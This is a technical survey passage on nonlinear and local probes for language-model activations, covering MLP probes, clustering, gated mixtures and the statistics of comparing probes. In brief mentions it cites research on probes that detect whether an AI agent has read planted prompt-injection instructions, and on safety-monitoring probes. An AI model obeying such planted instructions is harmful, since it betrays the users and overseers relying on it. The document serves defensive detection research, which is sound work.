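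The next choice is how many hidden layers to use. A second hidden layer folds a score that the first has already folded, which can produce many more pieces for the same number of weights. Some probes are very large. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) describes one with hidden layers of 8,192, 4,096 and 4,096 units, which predicts a score for every attention head in a model. With 4,096 input coordinates and 1,024 heads, it would have about 88 million weights.

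Extra depth doesn't reliably help. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) used probes to estimate Qwen3-4B's expected reward from its activations and a few other features. A linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.834 with the true values, compared with 0.754 to 0.814 for seven MLP probes with one to nine layers, and the MLPs showed no consistent trend with depth. The best MLP had a slightly lower average error than the linear probe (0.117 compared with 0.124), but the MLP with a single hidden layer had a clearly higher one (0.154).

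An MLP with two hidden units can copy any linear probe, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. If an MLP does worse than a linear probe on held-out data, the problem is in the fitting and doesn't show that the activations lack nonlinear information. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) probes for whether an AI agent has read malicious instructions planted in its input. Its linear probes had an average AUC of 0.964 over four layers, and none of its MLP probes on the same layers exceeded 0.947. All the probes used the same learning rate and ten passes through the data, which may have suited the linear probes better. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) runs a separate search over settings for each MLP.

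Weight decay shrinks the weights during training, much like a penalty on their squares. Doubling uᵢ and cᵢ while halving aᵢ leaves a ReLU unit's contribution unchanged, so the penalty favours the cheapest way of splitting the same fold between the layers. At the cheapest split, the sum of squares is

aᵢ² + ‖uᵢ‖² + cᵢ² = 2|aᵢ| √(‖uᵢ‖² + cᵢ²)

The right-hand side grows in proportion to the size of the fold, whereas an ordinary squared penalty grows with the square of that size. Proportional penalties tend to remove small, unhelpful terms entirely, so with enough weight decay, a wide probe can end up with only a few working units.

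The number of training examples matters less than which parts of the activation space they cover. If the training data contain only three of the four XOR corners, a linear score can fit all three, and an MLP trained on them may still get the fourth wrong. Near-duplicates add little coverage and can inflate the test score, because a flexible probe can memorise a training example and then classify its near-duplicate in the test set correctly. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* guards against this by keeping all versions of the same base question in the same cross-validation fold.

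A stopping rule also limits the fit, since a probe that trains longer can move further from its starting weights and fit more noise. The usual rule, early stopping, ends training when validation accuracy or loss has not improved for a fixed number of passes, called the patience. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses a patience of 10, a maximum of 100 passes and 15% of the training data for validation. With 2,000 examples in five folds, this is about 240 validation examples. At that size, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Chance therefore partly decides which pass looks best, so the final score has to come from a separate test set.

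The last choice is the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Different seeds can produce different probes that fit the training data equally well. For XOR, the network

s′ = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)

has the same scores at the four corners as the network s above. At the centre of the square, however, s is −1 and s′ is 1. Data at the corners cannot decide between them. Training with several seeds shows how much the accuracy varies, but detecting this kind of disagreement requires comparing the probes' predictions on individual inputs.

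### A country on the food axis

An MLP probe can find a concept without showing how the network encodes it. *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 challenge from the AI safety course provider BlueDot, gave entrants a network that detects eight features of a short text, such as whether it mentions food. At one layer, seven of the features each had their own direction. Entrants had to find the eighth and explain how the network encoded it.

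One solver trained a linear probe and a one-hidden-layer MLP probe on the layer's 64 coordinates. For seven features, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe's AUC was 0.487 and the MLP's was 0.987.

The solver then tried to rule out simple explanations. None of the 63 logical combinations of two other features it tested (AND, OR and XOR for each pair) matched the country label more than 51.2% of the time. Assigning each activation to the nearer of the two class averages was right only 49.5% of the time, so the country texts did not form one cluster away from the rest. Activation vectors were shorter on average for texts that mention a country, and length alone predicted the label better, with an AUC of 0.79.

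This suggested that distance from some centre mattered, so the solver fitted a quadratic probe to eight principal components, which had an AUC of 0.973, close to the MLP's. The quadratic part of the probe's score is xᵀAx, and the eigenvectors of A are the axes along which the score curves. One eigenvalue, −8.47, was more than three times as large in magnitude as any other. Its axis had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the linear probe's direction for food. The squared position along the food direction predicted country with an AUC of 0.976 by itself.

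The two features therefore share an axis. The sign of the position shows whether the text mentions food, and a position close to zero shows that it mentions a country. A probe with two hidden units can read the country feature using the score t − ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), where p is the position and t is a threshold. This is the solstice network with its sign reversed. Food and country were statistically independent in the solver's data, so a correlation between the labels doesn't explain the shared axis.

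Mentioning a country moves the activation down the axis in texts about food and up in other texts, the same kind of reversal as in the example of book and film reviews. Another solver described the encoding as an XOR with food. A linear probe fitted only to texts about food could detect whether a country is mentioned.

### Chemical properties, raw and corrected

In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) used MLP probes on a model that compresses a text description of a molecule into 256 numbers and then rebuilds the text. They treated these numbers as activations and probed them for 15 chemical properties.

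Some properties are easy to guess from the text alone. The number of heavy atoms (all atoms except hydrogen) has a rank correlation of 0.976 with the length of the description, so a probe could predict it by reading the length. Elabid and colleagues therefore fitted a linear regression from four text statistics, including length and the number of ring symbols, to each property. They subtracted its predictions and fitted new probes to what remained. The R² values on held-out molecules include:

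| Property | Linear, raw | MLP, raw | Linear, corrected | MLP, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy atoms | 0.975 | 0.996 | 0.655 | 0.933 |
| Fraction of saturated carbons | 0.895 | 0.982 | 0.831 | 0.966 |
| Rotatable bonds | 0.691 | 0.909 | 0.475 | 0.849 |
| Hydrogen-bond donors | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.462 | 0.778 |
| Bridgehead atoms | 0.152 | 0.785 | 0.121 | 0.771 |
| Spiro atoms | 0.088 | 0.628 | 0.073 | 0.608 |

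(Bridgehead and spiro atoms are two kinds of junction between rings.)

Overfitting is unlikely to explain the MLP's advantage. The probes had two hidden layers of 256 units, or about 132,000 weights, and the training set had about 636,000 molecules. Elabid and colleagues conclude that the model encodes properties such as the number of spiro atoms through nonlinear combinations of its coordinates.

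The corrected scores are weaker evidence than they appear because the correction removes only what a linear regression can predict from the text statistics. If a property depends on the square of the length, for example, part of that dependence remains, and an MLP can compute it from the length that the activation encodes. This may partly explain why the correction lowers the score for heavy atoms much less for the MLP than for the linear probe.

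The model rebuilds about 98% of the descriptions exactly, and each property can be calculated from the molecule. The 256 numbers must therefore contain almost everything needed to work out the number of spiro atoms, and a sufficiently flexible probe could calculate that count even if the model doesn't represent it. The linear results are easier to interpret, since an R² of 0.088 means that no single direction tracks the number of spiro atoms well.

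Elabid and colleagues also moved activations along the linear probes' directions and rebuilt the molecules from the changed activations. Six properties, including heavy atoms and saturated carbons, changed steadily in the intended direction. The MLP's raw R² was higher than the linear probe's by an average of 0.061 for these six properties and 0.360 for five others that they classed as nonlinear. Their main steering tests did not include those five, so it remains untested whether the larger gap for these properties goes with poorer steering.

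### When the MLP changes little

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on sentences such as "The cup is above the table", with six spatial relations and different objects in the training and test sets. The linear probe was 100% accurate at layers 8, 16 and 24, so an MLP could not improve on it. The MLP was also 100% accurate at layers 8 and 16, and reached 97% at layer 24. However, every sentence states the relation outright, so a probe could succeed by detecting the relation words without any representation of the scene. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether an MLP would help with layouts that the model has to infer.

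In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. Their prompts describe someone turning left or right several times in a room, and the model must work out what the person sees at the end. Linear probes identified the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers. The person's final orientation was harder to read. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model trained on both images and text, accuracy on it rose up to layer 20 and then fell.

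In preliminary tests, MLP probes raised accuracy for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the text-only LLaMA2-7B, but Yang and colleagues don't report by how much. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still did better, and its accuracy still rose and fell over the same layers. Yang and colleagues used linear probes for the main experiments partly for this reason and partly because an MLP might solve the task itself, which only requires adding up the turns and starting again from zero after each full circle.

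### Reading directions from a fitted MLP

An MLP has no single weight vector to inspect or steer with, and its hidden weights are hard to compare between runs because units can swap places or change scale without affecting the score. The gradient, which gives the direction in which the score rises fastest at a point, is more useful. Away from the folds, it is

∇s(x) = the sum of aᵢuᵢ over the units that are active at x

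The gradient of a linear probe is the weight vector w everywhere, while the gradient of a ReLU probe is constant within each linear piece and can change abruptly at the boundary between pieces.

Elabid and colleagues describe how to follow the gradient through the activation space:

x_new = x + η ∇s(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖

where η is a small step size. The researcher recalculates the gradient after each step, so the path can bend along a curve. She then has to check the network's output, because the formula guarantees at most that the probe's score rises for small enough steps. Elabid and colleagues leave steering with these gradients to future work.

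Gradients can differ between seeds even where the predictions agree. At the point (1, −0.8), the two XOR networks s and s′ both output 0.8, but their gradients, (1, −1) and (−1, −1), are at right angles. Elabid and colleagues refit their linear probes on 100 resamples of the data and found nearly the same direction each time for almost every property. The gradients of MLP probes need a similar check, with different seeds as well as different data.

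Averaging a probe's gradients over many inputs can hide the directions it uses. The gradient of s is (1, −1) on one side of its fold and (−1, 1) on the other, so on balanced data the average is zero. Averaging the matrix ggᵀ for each gradient g avoids this, because ggᵀ is the same for g and −g. The leading eigenvector of the average matrix is (1, −1) for s and (1, 1) for s′. Averaging over both networks gives a matrix with two equal eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors span the plane that contains the subject and verb features.

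## Local probes for clustered activations

A local probe divides the activation space into regions and applies a different rule in each. It suits a concept whose direction changes from one cluster to the next, like the favourable reviews that lie on one side for books and on the other for films. (A linear field probe also has many weight vectors, but it has one for each value of the concept; see "Keeping the probe linear by changing the target".)

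### Votes, clusters and gates

Nearest-neighbour voting needs no training. The researcher stores the training activations with their labels, 1 for yes and −1 for no. For a new activation x, she measures the distance to every stored activation, finds the k closest and averages their labels:

s(x) = (1/k) Σ yᵢ, summed over the k nearest training activations

The probe classifies x as positive when s(x) is above zero. With k = 1, each training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the probe fits any training labels perfectly, including random ones. A larger k smooths the boundary. If k equals the number of training examples, every input gets the same classification.

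The next procedure fits one linear probe per cluster. The researcher chooses a number of clusters K and runs a clustering algorithm such as k-means, which alternates between assigning each training activation to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its activations. She then fits a linear probe to the labelled examples in each cluster. A new activation gets the probe of the cluster whose centre is nearest:

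s(x) = w_c · x + b_c, where c is the cluster that minimises ‖x − μ_c‖

Here μ_c is the centre of cluster c. The clustering step ignores the labels, so it groups activations by their largest differences, whether or not those differences help identify the concept.

A gated mixture learns the regions and the linear probes together. Its score is a weighted average of K linear scores, with weights that depend on x:

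s(x) = g₁(x)(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + g_K(x)(w_K · x + b_K)

g_c(x) = exp(v_c · x + a_c) / Σⱼ exp(v_j · x + a_j)

The gates g₁ to g_K are positive and add up to 1. Gradient descent adjusts v, a, w and b at the same time, so the labels influence where the regions lie. The mixture has 2K(d + 1) weights, or 81,940 for ten regions and 4,096 coordinates. If the gates don't depend on x, the mixture is an ordinary linear probe.

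### Book and film reviews in numbers

Suppose two coordinates of the activation matter. The first is centered at 5 for book reviews and −5 for film reviews. The second is centered at 1 or −1, and its meaning reverses between the two kinds of review. Each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the four groups are equally common.

| Group | Centre | Label | Pooled linear score | Local linear score |
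|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, book | (5, 1) | yes | 0 | x₂ = 1 |
| Unfavourable, book | (5, −1) | no | 0 | x₂ = −1 |
| Favourable, film | (−5, −1) | yes | 0 | −x₂ = 1 |
| Unfavourable, film | (−5, 1) | no | 0 | −x₂ = −1 |

Because the two coordinates are uncorrelated here, a pooled linear probe fitted by least squares gives each coordinate a weight proportional to the average of label times coordinate. The four products are 5, −5, −5 and 5 for the first coordinate, and 1, 1, −1 and −1 for the second. Both averages are zero, so both weights are zero and the probe performs at chance.

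The gap between book and film reviews is five times the gap between the two sides, so k-means with two clusters separates the reviews by topic. Within each cluster, the mean of each side lies two standard deviations from the boundary, so the local probes are right about 97.7% of the time.

Nearest-neighbour voting also works. A favourable book review at (5.2, 0.7) is 0.36 from the centre of the favourable book reviews, 1.71 from the centre of the unfavourable ones and more than 10 from the centre of either group of film reviews. A gated mixture could give the linear score for books a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−x₁)) and the score for films the remaining weight. The combined score is then tanh(x₁/2) · x₂, which is 0.99x₂ at the centre of the book cluster and −0.99x₂ at the centre of the film cluster. Halfway between the clusters the two linear scores cancel, whereas the per-cluster probe switches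 abruptly from one rule to the other.

### Ten clusters, 200 examples each

Dividing a fixed dataset leaves less data for each probe. Take the earlier kernel example, in which the yes and no groups are 4 apart along one direction and every coordinate has independent noise of variance 1. A simple linear probe uses the difference between the two groups' averages as its weights. With n training examples and d coordinates, its expected accuracy is about

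Φ(2 / √(1 + d/(4n)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term d/(4n) comes from noise in the averages, which adds a small error to every weight.

| Training examples per probe | 4,096 coordinates | 128 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 95% | 98% |
| 200 | 79% | 97% |
| 40 | 65% | 93% |

If the concept has the same direction everywhere, splitting 2,000 examples evenly among ten clusters lowers accuracy from 95% to 79% with no benefit. If the direction reverses in half of the clusters, the pooled probe performs at chance, so 79% is a large improvement. Clusters are rarely equal in size, and one with only 40 examples would get a poor probe. Reducing the activations to 128 coordinates prevents most of the accuracy loss from splitting, if the reduction keeps the concept's direction.

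Accuracy estimates for each cluster are also noisy. Splitting a test set of 400 examples evenly among ten clusters leaves 40 per cluster, where an accuracy of 79% has a standard error of about 6.4 points. One compromise is to use a weight vector shared by all clusters, add a correction for each cluster, and penalize the size of the corrections. Small clusters then mostly use the shared direction.

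### Local probes for labelled concepts

Few researchers have fitted per-cluster or gated probes to labelled concepts in language models. Nearest-neighbour voting is more common, usually as a baseline. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, included it among five kinds of probe that they trained on Gemma-2-9B's activations for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. Each probe had up to 1,024 training examples, and they chose the number of neighbours, up to 100, on validation data. They also tried boosted decision trees, which are local because they divide the space into boxes. Logistic regression, a linear probe, most often had the highest test AUC at the layer they used. The tasks were ordinary ones, not selected for concepts that reverse direction, so the result shows that a local probe is a poor default but provides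 little evidence about the cases it suits.

A method close to a gated mixture appears in Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*. Their probe answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a phrase names an entity, by combining N linear scores:

s(x) = log(e^(w₁ · x) + … + e^(w_N · x))

The sum is close to the largest of the N scores, so each weight vector can specialise in one kind of yes example. There is no separate gate. In the review example, one weight vector could detect favourable book reviews and another favourable film reviews, with a constant added to each score. (Michael and colleagues applied the formula after a small hidden layer, so their regions are not regions of the original activation space.)

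The probe tended to put most examples in a few subclasses. On BERT-large's activations, it had 32 subclasses available for named entities but used an effective number of only 2.85, compared with 9.71 for the human annotators' categories. Michael and colleagues added penalties for using few subclasses and for assigning examples ambiguously. The effective number for named entities rose to 7.00, but accuracy on the yes-or-no question fell from 96% to 88%, and from 94% to 86% for grammatical dependencies between words. A gated mixture can collapse in the same way, so researchers should check how many gates it uses before interpreting its regions.

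### Clusters from labels: DirectProbe

*DirectProbe* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) uses labels to build the clusters, without training a classifier to predict the labels. One motivation was that a classifier's accuracy can depend on chance. On one task, the accuracy of the same MLP probe varied by as much as 7.9 percentage points across ten training runs.

DirectProbe starts with every training activation as its own cluster. It finds the two clusters with the same label whose centres are closest, and merges them unless the merged cluster would overlap a cluster with another label. It repeats this until no merge is possible. Two clusters overlap if their convex hulls do, where a cluster's convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of its points. A linear program tests for overlap by looking for a flat boundary between the two clusters.

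Flat boundaries separate all the labels in the training data if each label ends up with a single cluster, but probably don't if any label needs several. Zhou and Srikumar tested five language tasks on five representations, and 24 of the 25 combinations had one cluster per label. The exception was part-of-speech tagging on RoBERTa-large, which had 1,487 clusters for 17 labels.

That number exaggerates the difference. For RoBERTa-large, a linear classifier still fitted 99.97% of the 16,860 training words, all but about five. A few awkward points can block many merges because the algorithm is greedy and Zhou and Srikumar kept even the smallest clusters. Even when each label has one cluster, a linear probe may not be best on new data. An MLP was the most accurate classifier they found in 17 of the 24 separable cases.

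The clusters can also serve as a local probe that assigns each test activation the label of the nearest cluster, with distance measured to the convex hull. The results for BERT-base were:

| Task | Labels | Nearest cluster | Best of 21 trained classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of a preposition | 46 | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Function of a preposition | 40 | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Part of speech | 17 | 93.6% | 94.1% |
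| Relation between two nominals | 10 | 80.3% | 86.4% |
| Grammatical dependency | 47 | 87.5% | 91.5% |

Classifying by the nearest cluster always worked better than classifying by the single nearest training example. It fell furthest behind the trained classifiers on the two word-pair tasks, for which Zhou and Srikumar concatenated two activations. An ordinary distance counts every coordinate, including irrelevant ones that a trained classifier can learn to ignore.

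Distances between clusters also predicted which labels the best classifier would confuse. Zhou and Srikumar divided the range of distances into three equal parts, and on every task at least 93% of the errors were between labels whose clusters had a distance in the lowest part.

### Regions found without labels

Several recent methods divide the activation space without targeting a particular concept. Their regions could supply the clusters or gates for a local probe.

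The mixture of experts that Li and Sarwate used to study stratification (see "Probes, activations and curved representations") has a gate much like the one above. The gate maps the activation z to a shorter vector q = W_q z, takes the dot product of q with a learned key for each expert, divides by the square root of the number of coordinates in q, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Each of the seven experts rebuilds the activation from a dictionary of 32 vectors. The number of vectors an expert can use at a time ranges from 8 for the simplest expert to all 32 for the most complex.

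If the gate ignored its input and weighted the seven experts equally, the average number of vectors allowed would be 20. For RoBERTa, the averages in the five groups of activations were all between 19.5 and 20.7, so there is little sign that different groups needed experts of different complexity. For Llama-3.2-1B, the averages ranged from 11.7 to 19.1. The groups mostly matched the source of the text, with similar datasets sharing a group. Li and Sarwate did not test whether the groups help predict a labelled concept.

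A larger model of the same general kind comes from Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*. They described the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B as a mixture of up to 32,000 bell-shaped regions, each with a centre μ_c and ten directions of variation, the columns of W_c:

x = μ_c + W_c z + noise

The vector z gives the position within the region. The weight of region c for an activation is

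R_c(x) = π_c p(x | c) / Σⱼ π_j p(x | j)

where π_c is how common the region is and p(x | c) is how likely it is to produce x. These weights could replace the learned gates, and a probe could use the ten local coordinates instead of thousands. A probe with 200 examples per region would then have only 11 weights to fit.

One concept may still cover many regions. Shafran and colleagues compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, and a language model judged that 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour. For example, separate regions for happiness and surprise belonged to a wider neighbourhood of emotions. A probe for emotion with one rule per region would divide its examples more finely than necessary.

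The clustered manifolds of Specht and colleagues are harder to use in a probe. Each cluster contains at least 50 tokens, and every token has a degree of membership in each cluster. About 65% of tokens were in a cluster in early layers, but only about 40% were in late ones, so a per-cluster probe would need a fallback rule for the rest. Specht and colleagues used the clusters to compare layers and models, and did not probe for a labelled concept.

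They checked whether the clusters capture meaning across languages. For Qwen3-4B, English sentences and their Mandarin translations shared 24.5% of their cluster membership, averaged over layers. Randomly paired sentences shared 19.6%, so most of the overlap did not depend on the translation. For GPT-2, the figures were 14.1% and 14.0%.

Another study, *From Associations to Activations* (2026), uses nearest neighbours to compare whole spaces. For each word, it measures how many of the closest words in a model's hidden states are also among the closest in a reference space, such as one built from behavioural data. High overlap means the two spaces have similar local structure, but it doesn't show whether a particular labelled concept is readable.

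### Checking a local probe

Near-duplicates especially inflate the measured accuracy of nearest-neighbour voting. Suppose 30% of the test examples have a near-copy with the same label in the training set, and the activations otherwise contain no information about the concept. With k = 1, the probe gets that 30% right and half of the rest, so its accuracy is 65%. As with MLP probes, the remedy is to keep all versions of a text on the same side of the split. The researcher can also check how accuracy changes with distance to the nearest training example. A steep fall suggests that the probe depends on close copies.

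Clusters often follow the topic or the word instead of the concept. Shafran and colleagues found that many regions in Gemma-2-2B centred on a particular token, while those in Llama-3.1-8B more often covered a broad theme. A table of clusters against words, topics and data sources will usually reveal this. Such clusters can still be useful, as with the book and film reviews, but the probe may have learned a separate list of cues for each cluster.

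To test for that, the researcher can hold out a whole cluster, fit a probe on each of the others, and measure the AUC of the nearest cluster's probe on the held-out cluster. A high AUC means the clusters share a direction, in which case a pooled linear probe may be enough. An AUC near 0.5 means the learned rule doesn't carry over. In the review example, the film probe's AUC on books would be close to 0 because it ranks almost every pair the wrong way round, which is good evidence of a reversed direction. If the clusters follow individual words, she should hold out words as well.

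In high dimensions, the nearest neighbours can be uninformative. In the example with 4,096 noisy coordinates, a random training activation with the right label is closer to the test activation than one with the wrong label only about 53% of the time, although a good linear probe would be right about 98% of the time. To check for this problem, one can count how many of each test example's k neighbours share its label, then repeat the count with the training labels shuffled. If the two counts are similar but a linear probe succeeds, the problem is the distance measure. As with kernel probes, projecting the activations onto fewer directions may then help.

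Finally, an activation's cluster alone can predict its label. If 90% of the examples in one cluster are yes and 90% in the other are no, a probe that outputs a constant for each cluster is right 90% of the time. This can happen when the yes and no examples come from different datasets. The researcher should therefore compare the local probes with a baseline that assigns each cluster its most common training label, and report the probes' AUC within each cluster, where the baseline always scores 0.5.

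Shafran and colleagues ran a related test on Gemma-2-2B by discarding the directions within regions and keeping only the centres. They measured whether changing the selected parts of an activation changed the model's answer as predicted. The score for a city's continent was 86% with or without the directions, so the region alone was enough. The score for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question fell from 80% to 39% without them, so most of the useful information lay in the differences within regions.

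## Comparing a nonlinear probe with a linear one

The probe gap is the held-out performance of a nonlinear probe minus that of a linear probe on the same data. It depends on the activations, but also on how the researcher splits the data, how thoroughly she tunes each probe and how many examples she has. A careless comparison can make either probe look better than the other.

### Keeping everything else the same

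Both probes should get the same activations and the same training, validation and test sets, with related examples kept together. Hai and Li wrote their test sentences by inserting words such as "man" or "woman" into 340 contexts, and they kept all sentences with the same context in one cross-validation fold. An ordinary random split raised the linear probe's AUC by at most 0.011, because their design used the same contexts for both groups. Naturally occurring text doesn't have this balance, and a flexible probe can make more use of near-copies, so a random split may inflate the gap between the probes as well as their scores.

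Tuning effort is harder to equalise. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each of their five kinds of probe and chose among them by validation AUC. Ten values cover logistic regression's single penalty well, but their MLP had 225 possible settings (three depths, three widths, five learning rates and five strengths of weight decay), so ten random draws covered about 4% of them. An equal number of trials therefore favours the simpler probe. One remedy is to plot each probe's best validation score against the number of settings tried, and to keep trying more settings until both curves level off.

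Researchers must make these choices without using the test set. Kantamneni and colleagues pick the best method by validation AUC, record its test AUC, and then check whether adding a new method to the list improves that test AUC. When they added probes built on sparse autoencoders, the new probes had the best validation AUC on 14 of 113 tasks, but average test AUC fell slightly. The same procedure works for a nonlinear probe, and it measures how much a researcher would gain by having one available.

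If the comparison includes a baseline, the nonlinear probe should be run on the baseline too. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probes CLIP, a network that matches images with text, for spatial relations. In the early layers, an MLP probe extracted more spatial information than a linear one, scoring up to 0.214 on the study's measure. The same MLP scored 0.218 on a bag of words, which lists the words in a text without their order, so the early-layer gain is roughly what the MLP could get from the words alone. The gain had disappeared by the tenth layer.

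### Seeds and paired differences

Researchers should compare the two probes over several seeds, because random starting weights and data order can change which of two models ranks first (*When +1% Is Not Enough*, 2025). *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends using the same seeds and data splits for both methods and comparing them split by split. An easy split raises both probes' scores, so taking the difference between them removes much of the random variation.

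Comparing the probes example by example can also make the estimated difference more precise. Suppose a linear probe gets 85% of 400 test examples right and an MLP gets 88%. If we treat the two accuracies as independent measurements, the 3-point difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points. But if the probes disagree on only 40 examples, of which the MLP gets 26 right and the linear probe 14, the other 360 contribute nothing to the difference. Its standard error is then about 1.6 points, which still makes the evidence for a gap only borderline.

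*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) applies a paired t-test to the differences from 50 seeds. This test assumes that the seeds are independent, but seeds that only change how one dataset is split are not independent. Hai and Li measured how much this matters for the simpler question of whether a probe beats chance. They ran their whole procedure on pure noise, where a test at the 5% level should give a false positive 5% of the time. Treating five seeds as independent samples gave false positives 22% to 37% of the time.

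Averaging the seeds and treating them as one sample still gave 7% to 11%, because the folds of a cross-validation share training data. For n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the AUC of an uninformative score has a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊n₋))

and cross-validation inflated it by 17% to 31%. Hai and Li therefore multiply σ₀ by 1.4, which brought false alarms down to between 2% and 4%. With 300 balanced examples σ₀ is 0.033, so a probe needs an AUC above about 0.577 to count as better than chance. A test for a probe gap needs a similar check on shuffled labels, and a correction if the researcher looks at many layers or concepts.

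### Learning curves

A comparison at one training-set size gives only one point on each method's learning curve. *Comparative Experiments on Disambiguating Word Senses* adds that differences can vanish at that point only because every method has enough data to be near its best. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) give an example in which the ranking reverses as the training set grows. The label is the parity of certain bits in a long list. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong, for example, 10% of the time, and the other is the full list of bits. The noisy copy gives 90% accuracy from the start and never improves. The list is useless at first, but a learner that solves linear equations reaches perfect accuracy with it after about as many examples as there are bits. This example compares representations,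 but the ranking of two probes on one representation can reverse in the same way.

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured such a reversal. They trained two probes on 20 language models with between 32 and a million labels, using a fixed test set of 36,000 examples for each task. The small probe reads one layer at the last token. The large one reads every layer at every token and takes the maximum of its smoothed scores. When the probes judged whether statements were true using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the small one did better with up to about 9,100 labels and the large one did better with more. Neither probe has a hidden layer, so this is evidence about the effect of a probe's size and input. But an MLP also has more weights to fit than a linear probe, so for the same reason it could do worse with few labels and better with many.

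Wu and Wei describe the large probe's error, 1 − AUC, with a simple formula:

error = F + (0.5 − F) · D₀ / (D + D₀)

Here D is the number of labels, F is the error that remains with unlimited labels, and D₀ is the number of labels that covers half the distance from chance to F. Suppose a linear probe has F = 0.10 and D₀ = 300, while a nonlinear probe has F = 0.05 and D₀ = 3,000. Their AUCs would be:

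| Labels | Linear | Nonlinear | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.61 | −0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.85 | −0.04 |
| 30,000 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| Unlimited | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

A researcher who stopped at 1,000 labels would conclude that the nonlinear probe was much worse. Wu and Wei found that on many public datasets for monitoring language models, performance either reaches its ceiling at 32 labels or has not leveled off when the labels run out. Those datasets therefore cannot be used to reproduce the later rows.

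### Planting a curve

If the nonlinear probe does no better than the linear one, there may have been nothing nonlinear to find, or the probe may have needed more data to find it. A planted control can separate these explanations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses one to test an estimator of how fast a loss grows along a direction. The researchers constructed one direction where the loss grows as the fourth power and another where it grows as the square. Before trusting the estimator, they required it to return more than 3 for the first direction and about 2 for the second, and it returned 4.00 and 2.00.

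For probes, the researcher can plant a circle in the real activations. She chooses two perpendicular directions u and v and a random angle θ for each group of related texts, and adds

A (u cos θ + v sin θ)

to the activation. The planted label is yes when θ is within 45° of 0° or 180°, so about half of the examples are positive. Turning θ by 180° reverses the planted part of any linear score but leaves the label unchanged, so no linear probe can rank the examples better than chance. A nonlinear probe with the same settings and number of examples should succeed if A is large enough. She then reduces A until it fails. If the smallest circle it can find is larger than any plausible representation of the concept, the absence of a gap on the real labels is weak evidence.

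Testing whether a nonlinear probe can use curvature requires labels that a linear probe cannot separate. *Curveball Steering* (2026) generates two classes as separate patches on a sphere, with a little noise and an adjustable radius. This data suits a study of how to steer activations along a surface, but a flat boundary can separate two compact patches whatever the sphere's radius. A linear probe would therefore succeed, and the data could not show whether a kernel or MLP probe can use the curvature.

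### The curvature ceiling

Hai and Li give the most developed theory of when a nonlinear probe should win, and they tested it on synthetic data and on six language models. Their curvature result concerns two groups of activations whose centres lie on a sphere, a distance r apart along its surface. They write the curvature as κ = 1/R², where R is the sphere's radius. (This is the square of the curvature 1/R used earlier for a circle.) The straight-line distance between the centres is

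c = (2/√κ) sin(√κ r/2)

A sine is never more than 1, so c cannot exceed 2/√κ, the sphere's diameter. For κ = 4 and r = 1.5, the radius is 0.5 and the distance is

c = (2/2) sin(2 × 1.5/2) = sin 1.5 ≈ 0.997

The centres are 1.5 apart along the surface but less than 1 apart in a straight line, almost at the ceiling of 1.

A linear probe's AUC depends on the length of this chord, c, and on the standard deviation of the noise along it, σ. The best linear probe reaches an AUC of approximately Φ(c/(√2σ)), which is at most Φ(√2R/σ). When the noise is a tenth of the radius, this maximum is indistinguishable from 1, so even strong curvature does not harm a linear probe's performance. The maximum falls to 0.92 when the noise equals the radius and to 0.76 when it is twice the radius. On synthetic spheres, the full formula, which also accounts for spread along the surface, matched the measured AUC to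 within 0.013.

A probe that measured distance along the surface would measure the full separation of 1.5 between the groups. If its measurements were no noisier than those of a probe restricted to the chord, it would separate the groups better. Hai and Li's theory predicts this gain for a probe that follows the manifold.

They then tested for the gain and did not find it. They compared linear, RBF and MLP probes with an oracle that was given the true sphere, moved each activation to the nearest point on it and measured exact surface distances to the two centres. At κ = 4 and r = 1.5 the oracle had an AUC of 0.934 and the linear probe 0.933. Wherever the theory predicted a gain of more than 0.02, the RBF and MLP probes did no better than the linear probe.

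Hai and Li attribute this to the noise moving activations in every direction, including off the sphere. By the formula, an AUC of 0.933 at this chord implies noise of about 0.47, nearly as large as the sphere's radius of 0.5. Noise that large can push an activation near the centre of the sphere, and moving it back to the surface from there gives an almost arbitrary position. The surface distance is longer than the chord, but its measurement is correspondingly noisier.

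The design also left little room for a nonlinear probe to do better. The two groups are mirror images of each other, and each spreads equally in every direction around its centre. An activation is therefore more likely to belong to the group whose centre is nearer, so no curved boundary would be more accurate than the flat one midway between the centres. This is the easy case of separating one patch from another. Hai and Li did not include opposite arcs of a circle, where a linear probe must fail, which would have been a better test of what kernel and MLP probes can recover.

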